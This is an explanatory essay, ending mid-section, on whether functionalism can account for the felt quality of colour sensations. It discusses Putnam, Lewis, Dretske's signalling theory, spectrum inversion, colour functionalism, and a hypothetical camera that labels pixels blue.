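# Functionalism and the felt quality of sensations

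## What do functionalists claim about sensations, and what is a felt quality?

Functionalism is a theory in the philosophy of mind. Its central claim is that a mental state's kind is determined by its causal role, which consists of what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with the creature's other states. The state's material, whether nerve cells or circuits, matters only because it lets the state play that role. Many ordinary concepts are also defined by causal role. *What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) gives the example of a carburettor, which is anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine, regardless of its materials. Functionalists think of pains, beliefs and sensations in the same way, and theirs was the dominant view of the mind in the late twentieth century.

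Sensations are the hard case for functionalism. It suggests that a sensation is a blue sensation because of what it does, most obviously signalling that something blue is there. But seeing blue also feels a certain way, and critics doubt that any account of causes and effects can capture that felt quality.

### Felt quality

Experiences can differ in what it is like to have them, and the respect in which they differ is their felt quality, which philosophers also call a quale (plural qualia). *Inverted Qualia*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of seeing patches of vermilion, crimson and turquoise. For someone with normal colour vision, the three experiences differ in felt quality, and the crimson one is more like the vermilion one than like the turquoise one. Felt qualities can be narrow or broad. The experience of crimson has a narrow one that the experience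 of vermilion lacks, and both share a broader one with the experiences of seeing blood, strawberries and fire engines.

Colour words help to point out a felt quality, but they do not define it. The same encyclopedia entry compares this to introducing the name "Eugene Cernan" by saying that he was the last man to walk on the moon. The description tells the listener whom the name refers to, but Cernan would still have been Cernan had he never left Earth. Likewise, "what it is like to see something crimson" picks out a quality and leaves open whether crimson things must always produce it. If "the felt quality of blue" just meant "whatever blue things produce in people", nobody could sensibly wonder whether blue things produce different qualities in different people.

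Some philosophers mean much more by "qualia". Frank Jackson, who in 1982 used qualia to argue against the view that everything is physical, applied the word to features of mental states "which no amount of purely physical information includes". Daniel Dennett, who rejected qualia, took the word to mean properties that are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible in consciousness. Someone can deny that anything fits either description and still agree that crimson and turquoise look different, so part of the disagreement over whether qualia exist is about what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* distinguishes four senses of the term, and only in the broadest is it hard to deny that qualia exist.

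In one of the narrower senses, now perhaps the most common, qualia are intrinsic features of an experience, which could vary even if what the experience represents did not. Amy Kind (2026), in *Qualia*, explains "intrinsic" by contrasting mass with weight. An object has its mass purely because of how it is, whereas its weight depends on gravity. A causal role, like weight, is a relation to other things, so defining a felt quality as intrinsic rules out a functionalist account of it before the argument starts. But in the modest sense, a felt quality might turn out to be physical, functional or neither.

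The blue of a door, the experience of someone looking at it, and the English word "blue" are also three different things. The door's blue, or "objective blue", is a property of its surface, whatever that property turns out to be. The experience is an event in the viewer, and nothing in the viewer's head has to match the paint. The word is something English speakers learn to apply to doors of that sort. In an example John Locke gave in 1689, a violet produces in one man the idea that a marigold produces in another, and vice versa. Both men call violets "blue", and the violet has the same colour whichever of them is looking, so if anything differs, it is the experience. Philosophers do not always observe this distinction. Fred Dretske, for example, used "qualia" for the ways objects appear, so he counted the red of a tomato as one.

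### From behaviour to machine states

Functionalists were reacting to two earlier theories. One was logical behaviourism, a mid-twentieth-century theory which held that statements about the mind are equivalent in meaning to statements about what people are disposed to do. On this view, "Henry has a toothache" means roughly that Henry is inclined to moan and rub his jaw. But no mental state leads to behaviour on its own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes that it is going to rain but leaves without a coat or umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. What a belief makes someone do depends on what else he believes and wants, and behaviourists had hoped to do without such inner states. Pain raises another problem, because a determined person can hide it and a good actor can display it without feeling any.

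In the 1950s, identity theorists such as U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, much as water is H2O. The stock example identifies pain with the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, replied that this hypothesis was remarkably ambitious. If pain is one physical-chemical state, that state must be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam conceded that evolution might have produced such a state, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals contain nearly identical structures despite evolving separately. But the identity theory requires a shared physical state of this kind for every psychological state. It would be false if even one, such as hunger, had a different chemistry in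 octopuses and mammals.

Putnam took his proposal from the theory of computation, in which a machine table lists the output a machine will give and the state it will enter next for each combination of state and input. Block illustrates the idea with a device that indicates whether it has received an odd or an even number of "1"s. It has two states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1. If it receives a "1" in S1, it outputs "Odd" and moves to S2. If it receives a "1" in S2, it outputs "Even" and moves back to S1. Being in S1 is just standing in those relations to the inputs, the outputs and S2, so an engineer could build the device from gears or transistors.

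Something can happen to fit the table without being such a device. Someone could shout "one" twice at a bucket of water and afterwards pair the bucket's condition at each moment with S1 and S2. Block points out that the bucket would still not be a counter, because a real counter also *would have* responded correctly to inputs it never received.

Putnam hypothesized that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism, specified by a machine table that assigns probabilities to the transitions between states. He suggested that the organism would need sensors that normally signal damage to its body, and that the inputs from those sensors would have to rank very low in its preferences. He offered this as a conjecture about what pain is, similar to physicists' identification of temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy, and not as a definition of the word "pain". He also observed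 that the hypothesis was compatible with dualism, since a body joined to a soul could satisfy a machine table.

### Defining a state by its role

A machine table specifies the total state of a system at a moment. This makes it an awkward way to describe human beings, who can be in pain, hope for rain and hear a radio all at once. Most functionalists now use a method that David Lewis developed in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) from an idea of Frank Ramsey's.

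Lewis held that words for mental states get their meaning from a theory that everyone already knows, just as names can get their meaning from a story. In his example, a detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and tells what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they understand them because the story fixes their meaning. X is whoever did the things the story attributes to X, and likewise for Y and Z. When the listeners learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and no other trio, did all this, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

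Block's toy theory, which he cheerfully calls moronic, has two mental terms, "pain" and "anxiety":

> Sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and the utterance "ouch".

The next step is to replace each mental term with a variable and to assert that something fits the result:

> There are states *x* and *y* such that sitting on a tack causes *x*, and *x* causes *y* and the utterance "ouch".

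This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. If T(pain, anxiety) stands for the original theory, the Ramsey sentence is ∃*x*∃*y* T(*x*, *y*). Pain is then defined as the first member of the one pair of states that satisfies T, and anxiety as the second. If R is the role of being caused by tacks and causing both "ouch" and the other state, then pain is the state that plays role R. The definitions aren't circular, even though pain helps to define anxiety and anxiety helps to define pain, because the method defines both at once and the result contains no mental words. It does still contain the words "tack" and "ouch". Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's method removes the vocabulary of mental states but keeps the vocabulary of inputs and outputs.

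Lewis would build the real theory by collecting all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements affect one another. He would include only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A few of them may be false, so he requires only that a creature's states satisfy most of them. If pain is by definition the occupant of role R, and physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies role R, then pain is that neural state. Lewis thought this identification followed deductively, whereas earlier identity theorists had defended it on grounds of simplicity.

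In a footnote he applies the method to colour. A sensation of red is, roughly, the state that something red is apt to bring about in a person with open eyes in good light. He adds that one could equally define red as the property of things apt to bring about the sensation of red. He thinks both definitions might be correct, but admits that nobody could learn what either phrase means from these definitions alone, because each relies on the other.

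The toy definition doesn't mention that pain hurts. If tacks caused a state that led to anxiety and "ouch" but felt like a tickle, the definition would count it as pain. A functionalist would naturally answer that the toy theory is too simple, and that no state that felt like a tickle could meet a definition that included enough of pain's real causes and effects. The central disagreement is over whether a fuller description of pain's role would rule out such a state.

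### Where functionalists disagree

When someone sits on a tack and their C-fibres fire, a functionalist could identify the pain with either of two things. One is the firing itself, which occupies the role of pain and which philosophers call the *realizer*. The other is the more abstract condition of having some state or other that occupies that role. Lewis chose the realizer. On his view, the word "pain" works like "the winning number", which picks out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Likewise, "pain" refers to a brain state in humans and might refer to a circuit state in a robot. Many functionalists prefer the abstract condition because it allows a human and a robot with the same organisation to share the same mental state. But this raises a puzzle about causation, because if the firing of nerve fibres fully explains why someone winces, it is unclear what is left for the abstract condition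 to explain.

Lewis and Putnam also disagreed about the sort of claim they were making. For Lewis, functional definitions spell out what our words for mental states mean, a view called analytic or conceptual functionalism. Block gave the name "psychofunctionalism" to the alternative, in which the definitions come from scientific psychology and need not match what anyone means. Showing that "blue sensation" does not *mean* "state that signals blue things" would undermine an analysis of the phrase but not an empirical identification, just as temperature is molecular motion even though the word "temperature" does not mean that. The platitudes that analytic functionalism relies on may be so undemanding that something mindless satisfies them (Block's example is the economy of Bolivia), while a detailed psychological theory may exclude creatures that differ from human beings only in small ways.

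Functionalists must also decide where a role begins and ends. Block distinguishes "short-arm" roles, which stop at the surface of the body, from "long-arm" roles, which include the objects a creature sees and handles. A short-arm theory of colour sensation would mention what happens at the retina, while a long-arm theory would mention ripe tomatoes and the sky. Lewis's definition of a sensation of red is long-arm, and so is any proposal that a sensation is blue because it signals objective blue. The choice affects who shares a state with whom, since two people with identical nervous systems who live among differently coloured things have states with the same short-arm roles but different long-arm ones. The article on functionalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a drawback of short-arm theories. If the inputs are events in particular sensory receptors, the theory excludes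 creatures with other receptors, and it can't claim to analyse common knowledge, since most people know nothing about receptors.

### What would refute functionalism about felt quality

One set of facts *supervenes* on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs. The shape of a picture on a screen supervenes on the state of the pixels, because the picture cannot change unless some pixel changes. Every version of functionalism implies that mental facts supervene on functional organisation, so two creatures that are functionally alike must also be mentally alike. Philosophers call two such creatures *functional duplicates*. Whether two creatures count as duplicates depends on how detailed the likeness has to be and whether the roles are short-arm or long-arm.

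Because the claim includes the word "necessarily", a single possible counterexample would refute it, even if no actual one exists. Suppose two people could have exactly the same functional organisation and look at the same tomato, yet differ in the felt quality of their experiences. Then felt quality would not supervene on functional organisation, and functionalism about felt quality would be false. The same would follow if a person could have a functional duplicate with no experience at all. Functionalism about beliefs might survive, since two people whose experiences differed could still believe all the same things about the tomato.

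The two people in such a pair must be alike in more than behaviour, because functionalists, unlike behaviourists, also count differences in the inner states that lead to behaviour. The pair must also be possible, and describing it without contradiction does not show that it is. According to the entry on inverted qualia in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one could have known by reflection alone that gold has atomic number 79, yet most philosophers accept that gold could not have had any other. Failing to find a pair would not establish functionalism either, because felt quality might vary only when functional organisation varies and still be distinct from it.

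Philosophers usually look to colour for a pair because colour qualities form an orderly system, so it is possible to say exactly which quality would be exchanged for which. Colours vary in hue (red, green, bluish red and so on), saturation (how vivid the hue is, so that pastels have little and greys none) and lightness. Red, green, blue and yellow are *unique* hues, meaning that each has a shade with no trace of any other hue. There is a green, for example, that is neither bluish nor yellowish. Every other hue looks like a mixture of two unique hues, as purple looks both reddish and bluish. The unique hues also form two opponent pairs, red with green and blue with yellow, and opponents never mix, so nothing looks reddish green or bluish yellow. If the hues are arranged in a circle with opponents facing each other, a half-turn carries every red to a green and every blue to a yellow. A person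 whose colour experiences differed from other people's by that half-turn would be a case of what philosophers call *spectrum inversion*, although the full range of human colours, including saturation and lightness, is less symmetrical than the circle.

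## How could signalling blue make a sensation a blue sensation?

If someone stares at a yellow patch and then looks at a white wall, she sees a bluish patch, which psychologists call an after-image. Nothing on the wall or inside her skull is blue. According to the signalling account, she has a blue sensation because she is in a state whose function is to signal blue things. The state itself does not have to be blue, just as a warning of rain does not have to be wet. The account grew out of attempts to block the conclusion that the blue patch must exist somewhere outside the physical world.

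### Nothing in the head need be blue

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place described a mistake he called the *phenomenological fallacy*, which is to suppose that someone who describes how things look to her is describing objects on a kind of internal cinema screen. Place thought that people first learn colour words by applying them to things around them, and only later use those words for their experiences. On his account, someone who reports a blue after-image is saying that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when looking at a patch of blue light, so her report can be true even if nothing inside or outside her is blue.

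Smart analysed such reports in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), using the example of a yellowish-orange after-image. He proposed that a person who reports one is saying roughly that something is going on like what goes on when they are awake, have their eyes open and see an orange in good light. Philosophers call this analysis *topic-neutral* because "something is going on" leaves open whether the something is physical. Smart did not claim that the after-image is a brain process, because he thought that only the experience of having an after-image exists, and that this experience isn't orange.

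But this analysis leaves open how the two things going on are alike. If they are alike in having the same felt quality, the analysis has explained nothing about that quality. Smart replied that people can notice a likeness without being able to say what it consists in. He compared this to machines, since it would be easier to build one that reports whether two objects are similar than one that reports how they are similar. The brain might respond in the same way to a likeness among its own processes, and the likeness might be purely physical. That is plausible, but it leaves the analysis incomplete, because most of what goes on in someone who sees a blue door, such as the tensing of her eye muscles, has nothing to do with blue. On the signalling account, the likeness is that in both cases she is in a state whose job is to signal blue.

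The reasoning that Place criticised still appeals to people. In 2010 Mitchell Porter, who has a background in theoretical physics, posted an essay called *Consciousness* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many contributors expected physics and computation to explain the mind. Porter argued that if blueness exists at all, even if only in experience, then something somewhere is blue. According to physics, the brain contains only particles in changing arrangements, so he asked his readers where the blue was.

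A commenter named Hal asked what it would explain if the part of the brain that processes red really were red. He wrote that we would then have to wonder why the part that smells sewage didn't stink. Porter replied that he did not expect redness to be visible to someone examining a brain from the outside. He said redness was interior to consciousness but still had to be somewhere, and anyone who wasn't a dualist and denied that it was in the outside world had to put it in the brain.

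Porter returned to the subject in *Does functionalism imply dualism?* (2012), where a commenter called bryjnar made nearly the same diagnosis as Place. Bryjnar wrote that Porter kept confusing the experience of something green with the property of being green, and so assumed that whatever makes up the experience must itself be green. Under Porter's next post, *State your physical account of experienced color* (2012), another commenter pointed out that neurons can represent antiprotons without being antiprotons. These replies refute the inference from "I am having a blue experience" to "something is blue".

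A commenter called lavalamp had written that certain patterns of neuronal excitation "feel like green from the inside". Porter had already criticised answers of this sort in 2010. He argued that a physical description of firing neurons can cover the ions and the electromagnetic fields, but doesn't include how anything feels. In his view, anyone who adds that the firing feels like something has added a new property and become a dualist without noticing. One reductionist in the 2010 thread agreed that the phrase amounts to dualism if the explanation stops there. In the January 2012 discussion, a commenter called APMason pointed out that every rival theory faces the same problem, since its supporters must also explain how their preferred ingredient is "actually green". For Porter, that ingredient was quantum entanglement in the brain.

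A defender of the signalling account must therefore specify, in terms of causes, effects and functions, what makes a pattern of firing a sensation of blue. She cannot rely on "how it feels from the inside".

### What introspection finds

Introspection gives one reason to look to signalling. G. E. Moore remarked in *The Refutation of Idealism* (1903) that when we try to introspect the sensation of blue, all we can see is the blue. The sensation itself seems transparent, though Moore thought an attentive observer could make it out.

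In *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience* (1990), Gilbert Harman denied that we are aware of the intrinsic features of our experiences. In his example, a woman called Eloise looks at a tree and experiences all the colours as features of the tree and its surroundings, and none as features of her experience. He predicted that if she tried to attend to the experience itself, she would find only more features of the tree. Someone looking at a painting of a tree can attend to the paint, but Harman held that Eloise cannot attend in the same way to whatever in her brain represents the tree.

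If Harman is right, the blue that someone finds when she introspects is the blue her experience attributes to the door. We could then explain what makes her experience one of blue by explaining how a state of her brain can represent the door as blue. Signalling offers a physical explanation of representation.

Both stages of the argument can be challenged. When someone takes off her glasses, a door looks blurred but doesn't look as if it has fuzzy edges, so the blur seems to be a feature of her seeing. Harman's defenders can answer that a blurred experience represents the position of the edges less precisely. A harder objection is that an experience might have features that introspection misses. Transparency makes it reasonable to look for felt quality in what an experience represents, but it doesn't prove that nothing else contributes.

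### Indication and function

Fred Dretske gave the most developed account of how a physical state could represent a colour, chiefly in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). He started from *indication*. One condition indicates another if, in the circumstances, the first would not occur unless the second did. A tree's rings indicate its age in this sense, whether or not anyone counts them.

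Indication is too common to be enough for representation. In the comments on *Consciousness*, one commenter explained meaning with a thermometer, whose mercury height varies reliably with the temperature. Someone else asked whether the chirping of crickets is also about the temperature, since the number of chirps in 13 seconds plus 40 gives roughly the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The reply was that the rate of chirping does mean a particular temperature, but the chirping itself usually means other things. Dretske's theory explains that the cases differ because a thermometer's function is to show the temperature, whereas crickets chirp mainly to attract mates.

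A state also cannot indicate blue by mistake. If it occurs when nothing is blue, it does not indicate blue on that occasion. To allow for mistakes, Dretske defined representing something as having the *function* of indicating it. A car's fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank. If someone fills the tank with water, the needle still points to "full", and the gauge is wrong because it has not fulfilled that function. The gauge gets its function from its designer. Dretske thought that sensory states get theirs from natural selection, because the information they carried helped animals survive.

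He added a requirement about use. A sensory state has to supply its information to a system that can draw on it to learn and to guide behaviour. Putting these pieces together gives the signalling account in its modern form:

> A state is a blue sensation if and only if (a) under normal conditions it occurs when something blue is in view and not otherwise, (b) it has the function of indicating blue, and (c) the rest of the system uses it as a sign that something is blue.

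Suppose a man is looking for his blue mug on a crowded shelf. Light from the mug stimulates his retina, which sends signals to his visual cortex, producing a state there that normally occurs only when he is looking at something blue. His visual system has this state because it helped his ancestors pick out and recognise blue things. The state makes him reach for that mug and not the yellow one, and leads him to say "the blue one" if asked which is his. On the signalling account, nothing more is needed for him to have a blue sensation.

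The account must still specify *what* a state signals. Commenters on *Consciousness* discussed this through *The Simple Truth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's story about a shepherd who counts his sheep with pebbles in a bucket. One imagined an automatic version in which a curtain twitches whenever a sheep passes and a pebble drops into the bucket. Another replied that the device might just as well be counting noses, or acts of passing the curtain. Similarly, the state in the man's cortex could signal a blue surface, a certain kind of light reaching his eye, or a certain response in his retina, since it occurs with all three. Dretske could reply that colour vision evolved because it helped animals deal with objects, and that information about their own retinas was no use to them. That makes the surface the best candidate, although evolutionary history may not be precise enough to decide between "blue"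 and some closely related property.

### Blue with nothing blue in view

People experience blue in dreams, in hallucinations and under the influence of drugs, when no blue thing is present. An account based on function is compatible with these cases, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it, just as a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is still signalling a fire. The cases would refute the idea that a blue sensation is simply a state that blue things are causing now.

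Porter raised the example of a hallucinated banana in the 2010 thread. He wrote that everyone agrees no yellow object is present, but his opponent seemed to think that the hallucination wasn't yellow either, and that the brain had merely tagged some neural event as yellow. The opponent more or less accepted this, saying that the part of the cortex that fires at yellow objects has fired, and the rest of the brain behaves as if a yellow banana were there.

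An example from Harman makes this answer less strange. The explorer Ponce de León was looking for the Fountain of Youth, which didn't exist. He wasn't looking for an idea of a fountain, since he already had one, and it would be a mistake to infer that he was looking for some other mental fountain. Similarly, someone can have an experience that represents a yellow banana when there is no yellow banana, physical or mental, before her.

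A commenter on *State your physical account of experienced color* argued that wavelengths are incidental to the experience of green, because people can have it on LSD, in a dream or through synaesthesia, a condition in which, for example, a printed letter makes someone experience a colour. Another replied that "the feeling of green" is how the brain encodes the information "green". Anything that encodes information can encode it wrongly, they said, so LSD may cause the brain to encode green light when there is none. The first commenter objected that this treated dreams and drug experiences as "bugs" and so needed one explanation for ordinary seeing and another for everything else.

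That complaint does not apply to the functional version of the reply. Whether someone is seeing a leaf or hallucinating one, she is in a state that has the function of signalling green. The explanation of her experience is the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the signal is correct. But the critic also suggested that evolution might have used quite different qualities for the same task, so that other people might have feelings of heat and cold where we experience colours. The possibility of false signals has no bearing on that suggestion. The term "encoding" describes what information a state carries, but the critic was asking why a state that carries it should have one felt quality and not another.

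Synaesthesia is a further difficulty for the account. Commenters on *Consciousness* discussed colour-blind synaesthetes who experience colours that their eyes cannot register. If a state's function depended on what had caused it during the person's own life, these sensations would have no colour to signal, because no coloured object had ever produced them. Dretske's appeal to evolution helps, since the state could have acquired its function in ancestors with normal eyes. One commenter, a synaesthete with normal colour vision, also described "a kind of greenish-purple" that was green and purple at once. A defender of the account could suggest, as a reasonable guess, that two states with separate functions were occurring together in a combination that ordinary vision never produces.

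Donald Davidson (1987), in *Knowing One's Own Mind*, imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate would walk and talk as he did, but it would have no evolutionary history. If functions come from evolutionary history, none of its states would have the function of indicating blue, and it would have no colour experience at all. Dretske accepted this consequence. Functionalists who find it incredible can take a state's function from what it does for the system now, but they then have to say which of its present effects belong to its function and which are malfunctions.

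### What is objective blue?

Someone who says that a state signals blue also has to say what blue is, and physics does not supply an easy answer. Light can have any mixture of intensities at different wavelengths, but the colour-sensitive cells of the normal human eye, the cones, come in only three kinds. If *I*(λ) is the intensity of the light at wavelength λ, and *s*(λ) is the sensitivity of the short-wavelength cones, then their response depends on the total

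> *S* = ∫ *I*(λ) *s*(λ) dλ

The medium- and long-wavelength cones have their own sensitivities, which give two more totals, *M* and *L*. Infinitely many mixtures of light produce the same three totals. These mixtures, called *metamers*, look alike in the same surroundings because the cones respond to them identically. Screens depend on metamers, for example when they show yellow by combining light from red and green dots.

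Blue things are physically varied as well. The sky scatters sunlight, a sapphire absorbs part of it, and a screen emits light. In *Color* (2020), Jonathan Cohen argues that things can share a colour despite such differences. On his view, which he calls colour functionalism, red is the property that disposes things to look red, whatever their physical structure. This theory is separate from functionalism about sensations, but a defender of the signalling account could adopt it to explain what blue sensations signal.

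The trouble is that Cohen explains "looks red" in terms of experiences of red. With blue in place of his red, his explanation has three steps:

> Blue is the property that disposes things to look blue. A thing looks blue to someone if attending to it causes her, in the appropriate way, to have an experience of blue. An experience of blue is a type of mental state that attending to blue things typically produces.

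Cohen admits that these steps form a circle, as Lewis's paired definitions of red and the sensation of red did. He argues that this is not a serious defect, because children can enter the circle by learning to identify some blue things that people point out to them. He adds that his claim is about what a colour is, not how to recognise one. People similarly learn to recognise water as the clear stuff from the tap before they discover what water is.

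This defence works better for Cohen than for the signalling account. Cohen leaves open what colour experiences are, and allows that they might be functional states, neural states or irreducible feels, whereas the signalling account is supposed to explain what they are. If a blue sensation is a state that has the job of signalling blue, and blue is whatever normally produces blue sensations, then a blue sensation is a state that has the job of signalling its own normal cause. The same is true of a yellow sensation, so the definition no longer distinguishes blue from yellow. Pointing at the sky doesn't fix this, because the definition still doesn't mention the sky. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman raised a similar objection to theories that define colours by how things look, in *Colour as a Secondary Quality* (1989).

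To avoid circularity, the account needs a description of blue that doesn't mention blue sensations. *Philosophy and Color*, a chapter on theories of colour, describes a proposal to group lights and surfaces by their effect on the human visual system. An object would be red if the light it reflects produces a certain ratio of cone responses, and blue could be defined the same way. This definition isn't circular, because cone responses are physical events that can be measured without knowing how anything looks. It also correctly puts metamers in the same class. However, the chapter questions whether such a ratio captures the central features of colour as people experience it, such as the difference between unique and mixed hues. The proposal would identify which things a blue sensation signals, but it wouldn't explain that difference.

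Another option is to describe the effects of colours through what they enable people to do. Smart suggested in 1959 that to call something red is to say roughly that a normal observer would have trouble picking it out from a heap of geranium petals, but not from a heap of lettuce leaves. Philip Pettit's *Looks as Powers* (2003) develops a related idea. It argues that something looks red by giving those who see it certain abilities, such as grouping it with some objects and separating it from others, or keeping track of it against a background. These abilities can be described without first mentioning a red sensation. The drawback is that the look of a colour then consists in a set of abilities, and a critic will deny that sorting things correctly amounts to their looking blue.

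Differences between observers complicate all of these definitions. Cohen reports that people with normal colour vision place unique green anywhere between 490 and 520 nanometres, so a light that looks purely green to one person can look slightly bluish to another. He proposes that colours are relative to viewers and circumstances, which avoids having to choose between the two observers. On this view, the same lump of coal can be grey for Jack when it is beside a darker surface and black for Jill when it is beside a lighter one.

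A defender of the signalling account would have to use this idea carefully. If a person's blue sensation has the function of signalling "blue for me, under this light", then a white shirt that looks blue to her under a blue lamp has the property her sensation signals, and she has made no mistake. Cohen can still say that she is wrong to call the shirt blue, because in ordinary conversation "blue" means blue for normal viewers in normal conditions. But what people mean by a word cannot determine the function of an animal's visual state. A follower of Dretske would instead determine that function from the conditions in which the animal's colour vision evolved, and these may not settle who is right when two normal human beings disagree about a borderline green.

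### A camera that labels pixels blue

Even with a satisfactory definition of blue, the account's conditions are very easy to meet. An example is a camera above a conveyor belt, connected to a mechanical arm that sorts parcels. For each pixel, the camera records the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. A program converts these numbers into a saturation between 0 and 1 and a hue, which is an angle on a colour circle with pure blue at 240 degrees. It labels a pixel "blue" if the hue is between 200 and 260 degrees and the saturation is above 0.3.

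A pixel from a blue parcel might have the values 40, 90 and 200. When the blue value is the largest, the standard formula gives

> hue = 60 × (4 + (red − green) ÷ (largest − smallest)) = 60 × (4 − 50 ÷ 160) ≈ 221 degrees

The saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest values divided by the largest, or 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8. The program labels the pixel "blue", and if most of a parcel's pixels get that label, the arm puts the parcel in the blue bin.

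The label occurs under normal conditions when a blue parcel is in view, it has the function of indicating blue, and the rest of the machine uses it as a sign of blue. The machine can also make mistakes. If bluish light from the sky falls on a white parcel, a pixel might read 130, 150 and 200, which gives a hue of 223 degrees and a saturation of 0.35, and the program will wrongly apply the label "blue". If these three conditions are sufficient for having blue sensations, this machine has them.

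Few people would accept that, so a defender of the account has to add requirements. Dretske's requirement that the signal serve a system capable of learning would exclude a sorter with fixed rules, but it might allow one that adjusted its thresholds after each error. A functionalist could also require a state to play much more of the role that a blue sensation plays in a person, including its effects on memory, comparison, emotion and thought. This leaves open whether any machine could meet that standard. The sorter shows that the signalling role alone does not explain why seeing blue feels like anything.

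Commenters encountered the same difficulty under *State your physical account of experienced color*. One pointed out that webcams and computers already detect green, and image-editing software can find and remove red eyes from photographs. Another answered that a computer detects only a value in its green channel, which is not the green that people see. A third wrote that nobody knows how to program a function called "seeRed()", and was asked how a computer would function differently if it did represent colour as we experience it. One reply was that it would have "conscious qualia", which does not describe a difference in function. Another was that it might say things like "what a beautiful sunset", which is a functional difference, but in what the computer would do with the signal after detecting the colour. The bare signalling account does not require anything so elaborate.

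## Is signalling blue what the words "blue sensation" mean?

Someone who denies that the parcel sorter has blue sensations may be using "blue sensation" for something other than a signal. Everyday English doesn't settle what the phrase means, because expressions like "red sensation" are philosophers' jargon, as Byrne points out in *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities*. People do speak of "an experience of red", but there "red" refers to the colour, just as "the Taj Mahal" in "an experience of the Taj Mahal" refers to the building.

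In *Functionalism and Sensations*, Brown suggests that a functionalist could define the sensation of blue as a state that has some qualitative character, has a definite place in an arrangement of such qualities, and reliably signals objective blue. Brown admits that this leaves "has qualitative character" undefined. The definition also requires only *some* quality in the right place, but a person who looks at the sky and thinks "a sensation like that" seems to have a particular quality in mind.

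### One speaker and three readings

The phrase "blue sensation" has at least three readings. On the *community reading*, a blue sensation is one with the felt quality that blue things normally cause in members of the speaker's community. On the *representational reading*, it is a sensation that represents something as blue, whatever its felt quality. On the *quality reading*, it is a sensation with *this* quality, which the speaker picks out by attending to an experience.

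For most people all three readings cover the same sensations, so nobody has to choose between them. But imagine Nora, who has lived since birth with the kind of inversion that Locke described. The sky gives her the quality that her neighbours get from lemons, and vice versa, but she calls the sky "blue" as they do. Whether she has a blue sensation depends on the reading:

| Reading of "blue sensation" | Nora looks at the sky | Nora looks at a lemon |
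|---|---|---|
| Community | No | Yes |
| Representational | Yes | No |
| Quality, as her neighbours pick it out | No | Yes |
| Quality, as Nora picks it out from the sky | Yes | No |

The representational reading can make the signalling account true by definition. If "represents blue" just means "has the function of signalling blue", then a blue sensation is a state that signals blue, just as a fire alarm is a device that signals fires. But the account avoids counterexamples on this reading only because the definition leaves out felt quality. Nora's sensation of the sky counts as blue even though the sky looks to her the way lemons look to everyone else. On the community reading, and on the quality reading as her neighbours use it, the account is a substantial claim, and Nora would be a counterexample because the sky puts her in a state that signals blue but lacks the felt quality of other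 people's blue sensations.

Nora's story raises a question about meaning even if she is biologically impossible. Anyone who understands "bachelor" can see that a story about a married bachelor makes no sense. Nora's story does seem to make sense, which is evidence that "has that quality" and "signals blue" differ in meaning. Some real people may be somewhat like her. Nida-Rümelin (1995), in *What Mary Couldn't Know*, describes a hypothesis about how colour blindness is inherited, which predicts that a few people have an unusual distribution of retinal pigments, so that what looks greenish to others looks reddish to them. She adds that such people might still differ detectably from others.

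The community reading also has an individual version. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers distinguishes the quality that red things typically cause in *my community* from the quality that they typically cause in *me*. On the community version, a sentence about someone's sensation is true or false no matter who says it, but Nora may be wrong every time she reports a blue sensation and never find out. On the individual version she is right, but her neighbours use the same words for a different quality. Chalmers does not try to decide which concept the public phrase expresses, since anyone can use both.

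### Defining a word and fixing its reference

Even if blue sensations are the ones that blue things cause, it does not follow that being caused by blue things makes them blue sensations. Saul Kripke explained why in the 1970 lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*. A description can give the meaning of a word, or it can merely fix what the word refers to, as "the last man to walk on the moon" does for the name "Eugene Cernan".

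"The sensation that blue things cause" could work in the same way. Suppose everyone had been born like Nora. If the description gives the meaning of "blue sensation", the sky would still have caused blue sensations. If the description only fixes the reference, "blue sensation" stands for the quality that the sky *actually* causes in most people, and in the imagined case they would get that quality from lemons. Chalmers finds it plausible that colour phrases for experiences refer in this second way. Blue or red things fix what the phrases refer to, but this may be an intrinsic quality that such things need not have caused.

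Lewis would reject this treatment of the phrase. He compared "pain" to "the winning number", and if "blue sensation" works the same way, it applies in each possible situation to whatever state has the right role there. In a world of Noras, the state the sky causes would be the blue sensation. The dispute depends largely on which description of the imagined world people find natural, and that may reflect the reading they already had in mind.

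Kripke's distinction shows how a person could point to a quality by mentioning blue things, but not that the quality exists. Byrne raises this doubt about the philosopher Joseph Levine, who used "reddish" for a quality of his experience when he looked at a red diskette case. Clearly, Levine can tell that he sees the case and that it looks red to him, but Byrne thinks it much less clear that he is also aware of a quality of a mental event. If Harman was right that people who examine their experiences find only the apparent features of objects, Levine's attempt to pick out a quality of his experience may pick out only the fact that the case looks red. The quality reading would then describe nothing beyond how objects look.

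### The beetle in the box

The case for a public meaning starts from how children learn colour words. A parent can point to a mug or the sky, but not to the child's sensation, and can check only whether the child calls the right things blue. Later the child learns to say that something merely "looks blue", and other people again judge whether she has understood by what she says and does. Nora would pass all these tests. If the meaning of a phrase is what competent speakers have in common, the unusual quality of her sensation seems not to be part of it.

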